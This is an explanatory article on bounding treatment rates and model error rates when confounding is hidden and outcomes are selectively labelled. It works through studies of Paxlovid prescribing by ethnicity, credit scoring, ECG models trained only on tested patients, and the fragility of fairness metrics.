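Byun and colleagues give an example in which 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived without treatment, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 patients who needed it. The treatment rate among patients in need is therefore between 44% and 56%, however strongly hidden factors influenced the doctors. In general, if r is the risk of death without treatment and t is the share of all patients treated, this rate lies between (t + r − 1)/r and t/r, with both bounds cut off at 0 and 1.

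Recorded characteristics can narrow the possible range for the share of patients needing a drug who received it. Suppose 30 of 100 patients would die without the drug and doctors give it to 30 patients. From these totals alone, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Now suppose 50 of the patients are old, of whom 29 would die without the drug and 5 get it. Of the 50 young patients, 1 would die without it and 25 get it. Then at most 5 + 1 = 6 of the 30 patients who needed the drug received it, or 20%.

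The method does not use outcomes from after the drug arrived, since these may not be measurable yet. If they are available, the same assumptions give an exact answer. In the invented hospital, earlier records would show that 20 patients in each group die without the drug. In the majority, 5 untreated patients died, so the other 15 must have received the drug. In the minority, 14 patients died, so only 6 of the 20 received it.

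### Limiting the confounding

When the bad outcome is rare, the range without outcome data is useless. If 1% of patients would die and doctors treat 13%, they could have treated all of the needy or none of them. Byun and colleagues therefore add a sensitivity parameter, γ. It compares the chance of treatment for patients who would die without it with the chance for those who would survive, among people in the same group with the same record. Neither chance can be more than γ times the other. The treatment rate among the needy then lies between

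t / (r + γ(1 − r)) and t / (r + (1 − r)/γ).

At γ = 1, both ends of the range equal t. If r is small, the range is roughly t/γ to γt. In the invented hospital, majority doctors treated 75% of the patients in need and 19% of the others, so γ would have to be at least 4.

### Who got Paxlovid

Byun and colleagues applied this to Paxlovid, a drug for Covid-19 patients at high risk of severe illness. They used a US database that pools records from 76 centres to study outpatients who had tested positive and met the drug's eligibility rules. There were 87,584 such patients from before the drug became available and 77,412 from afterwards. The outcome was death. The records included age, diabetes, obesity and four heart, lung and circulatory conditions.

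| Group | Treatment rate once the drug was available | Death rate before it was available |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| Black | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Asian | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Black patients had the highest death rate and the lowest treatment rate. With no limit on confounding, the ranges were uninformative, as expected for such a rare outcome. When confounding was limited, the range for Black patients in need was entirely below the range for White patients up to γ = 1.11, and below the range for Asian patients up to γ = 1.21, after allowing for sampling error.

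The researchers judged these values by estimating how much a diabetes diagnosis changed a patient's chance of treatment. The ratio was at most 1.09 for any patient. They concluded that only a hidden confounder more influential than diabetes could explain the disparities.

This comparison is cautious in one way, because a hidden factor affects γ only to the extent that it is more common among patients who would die. If a factor doubled the chance of treatment, and half of those who would die had it compared with 30% of the others, γ would be only 1.5/1.3 = 1.15. But diabetes is a weak standard if it hardly influenced prescribing. The recorded characteristics also leave out vaccination, which lowers the risk of death and may affect whether a doctor prescribes.

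The direction of the confounding matters more than either point. The ranges for Black and White patients meet only if doctors steered the drug towards Black patients who would die without it and away from White patients who would die without it. If doctors instead recognised danger equally well in both groups and were twice as likely to treat patients who needed the drug, then by the group rates in the table it would have reached about 16% of the Black patients and 25% of the White patients who needed it, almost the same ratio as before. The 1.11 figure therefore understates how robust the finding is to a hidden factor that works the same way in both groups, but the finding is fragile if doctors read one group's symptoms better than the other's, as in the invented hospital.

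### What would break the method

The earlier period has to represent the later one, which is doubtful for Covid-19. The later period began on 22 December 2021, around when the milder Omicron variant was replacing Delta in the United States. Immunity from vaccines and past infections also increased, and many mild cases probably went unrecorded because people tested at home.

A lower risk of death affects the three calculations very differently. The Paxlovid result barely changes, because r is already close to zero. At γ = 1.11, the upper limit for Black patients is about 9.0% whether their risk is 1.7% or 0.6%. But in the example with 90 deaths per 100 patients, a fall to 60 would widen the true range from 44–56% to 17–83%, so an auditor who relied on the old figure would be far too confident. The exact calculation is the most vulnerable, because it would count everyone who survived because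 the virus was milder as a needy patient who had received the drug.

A change over time in which patients are needy could also distort the Paxlovid result. Suppose doctors treat 20% of old patients and 10% of young ones, regardless of ethnicity, and that 80% of needy patients are now old, among both Black and White patients. The true treatment rate among the needy is then 18% for both ethnicities. If only half of the Black patients who died in the earlier period were old, compared with 80% of the White patients who died, the method would estimate 15% for Black patients and 18% for White ones.

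Together, the two assumptions imply that each group's patients have the same mix of recorded characteristics in both periods. An auditor can test this, but passing the test would not show that the virus was equally dangerous in both periods.

Treatment records may also be misleading. Byun and colleagues left out centres with treatment rates below 10%, because those centres might not have recorded every prescription. This exclusion would make the disparity look smaller if Black patients more often attended centres that really did prescribe little. Missing records would make it look larger if Black patients more often got the drug somewhere that did not report to the database.

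### Error rates when doctors choose whom to test

A model's error rates raise a similar problem, because a hospital may learn whether a patient had a heart attack only if a doctor orders a test. Suppose a model flags 200 of the 1,000 patients in each ethnic group, doctors test everyone it flags, and 60 of those 200 have had a heart attack. Among the 800 unflagged patients in each group, doctors test 200 in the majority and find 10 heart attacks, but test 100 in the minority and find 5. The table shows the share of all heart attacks that the model flagged.

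| Heart attack rate among untested patients | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (tested patients only) | 86% | 92% |
| Half the rate of tested, unflagged patients | 71% | 73% |
| The same rate | 60% | 60% |
| Double the rate | 46% | 44% |

Among tested patients, the model seems to work better for the minority, but only because doctors checked for fewer of its mistakes in that group. If untested patients have heart attacks at the same rate as tested ones, the model works equally well in both groups. Suppose instead that the rate among untested patients is half the tested rate in the majority and twice the tested rate in the minority, perhaps because doctors overlook minority patients' symptoms. The model then catches 71% of heart attacks in the majority and 44% in the minority.

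Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. For patients with a given record,

overall risk = risk among the tested + share untested × δ,

where δ is the risk among untested patients minus the risk among tested ones. The analyst chooses limits for δ, and the method finds the best and worst performance that they allow. Rambachan and colleagues describe three ways to choose them:

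- Assume that the risk among untested patients is within certain multiples of the risk among tested patients, as in the table.
- Use a substitute outcome that is available for everyone, such as later health. This assumes that the substitute matches the true diagnosis as often among untested patients as among tested ones.
- Use something that affects testing but is unrelated to the disease, such as the shift on which a patient arrives. If one shift tests 80% of patients and finds heart attacks in 12% of all arrivals, the true rate must be between 12% and 32%, and this range applies to the other shifts too.

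Their example uses 372,346 loan applications to an Australian bank, which learned about defaults only for the third of applications that led to a loan. A credit score had an AUC of 0.637 if the other applicants were as likely to default as borrowers with the same records. If those applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be between 0.575 and 0.705.

Conclusions about groups depended on the measure. The score's mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest, and this gap persisted until the multiple reached 1.69. The two groups' AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.616 and 0.603. At a multiple of 1.25 the AUC ranges overlapped, so the data could not establish a disparity. Rambachan and colleagues describe the overlap as ruling one out, but a difference of up to 0.09 would still fit the data.

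### Heart disease in untested patients

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that a model trained on tested patients can fail badly on untested ones. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients who had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among 65,854 visits by untested patients, the AUCs for death or another major cardiac event within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478. The models therefore tended to give lower scores to patients who had an event than to patients who did not.

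This is probably because testing is a collider, like hospital admission. A patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe pain or a blood result, so the model can learn to associate normal-looking ECGs with disease. The comparison is imperfect because the two outcomes differ, and doctors may also avoid the procedure in some very frail patients.

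In a simulation, weighting tested patients by their true chance of being tested prevented the reversal, but this chance depended on information the model lacked. Weighting them by the model's inputs did not prevent the reversal.

Training a model on a narrower target, blocked arteries, worked better. Blocked arteries often show on an ECG, and the model had an AUC of 0.709 among untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Schubert and colleagues do not compare ethnic groups, but if doctors test one group more readily than another, a model could work in one group and fail in the other.

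### Wrong labels, missing people and unequal care

Comparisons of error rates can also mislead when every patient has a recorded outcome. *The Fragility of Fairness* examines three problems in standard fairness datasets. It reports that 69% use a questionable stand-in for the outcome of interest, 85% leave out part of the relevant population, and in 85% the organisation's own policies affect the outcome. All three problems occur in 61%. (The paper's own list of 12 datasets with a real decision behind them gives slightly higher shares.)

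One of the paper's sensitivity analyses examined a model trained on the Adult income data to have equal error rates across groups. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible. Such small percentages can have this effect because an error rate may depend on very few people. If 2,000 of 10,000 patients belong to a minority and 10% of those 2,000 have a disease, the minority's rate of missed cases is calculated from 200 patients, while 5% of all labels is 500.

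Demographic parity was the least fragile measure because it does not use outcomes. That is no reason to prefer it, since it does not measure whether the model identifies the patients who need care. Measures of how often a positive or negative prediction is correct were the most fragile.

Some labelling errors do not bias the measured share of true cases that a model detects. Suppose doctors miss some heart attacks but never diagnose one wrongly, and within each ethnic group the misses are unrelated to the model's predictions. The recorded cases in each group are then a representative sample of the true ones, so the measured share is correct. If doctors and the model miss the same cases with unusual symptoms, the measured share will be too high.

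The only hospital dataset in the list covers readmission of patients with diabetes. The paper finds no selection problem there, which is reasonable if the model is used only for people already in hospital. But it treats readmission as an imperfect measure of illness and warns that quality of care may differ between groups.

Unequal care can make an accurate model look biased. Suppose patients in both groups have a 20% risk of death without treatment, and treatment halves it. If doctors treat 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority, the death rates are 14% and 18%. A model that correctly predicts 20% without treatment would seem to overestimate the majority's risk by 6 points and the minority's by 2. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes this as treatment-induced bias rather than true miscalibration. Adjusting the model to match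 these death rates would give majority patients lower scores because they had received better care.

### When error rates should differ

Even with complete and correct data, equal error rates are not always the right target. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* points out that the best possible model usually performs differently in groups with different patterns of illness. Suppose a model flags patients with a 40% risk but not those with a 5% risk, and both figures are correct in every group. If 20% of the majority and 50% of the minority are at high risk, the model catches 67% of the majority's cases and 89% of the minority's. The paper recommends also comparing groups after weighting them to have similar characteristics, which again requires those characteristics to be recorded.

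Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a better algorithm exists. One of their examples is a programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the difference in enrolment rates between groups. Their question can sometimes be answered without knowing the outcomes of untested patients. If tests show that at least 60% of all patients with a certain record need the programme, enrolling them all is more accurate than refusing them all, even if none of the untested patients need it.

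Liu and colleagues show how to check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm the best available. If none would, they construct an alternative that makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the enrolment gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. A hospital could adopt that alternative without knowing why its doctors tested some patients and not others, but the researchers have not yet published an application to real patients.
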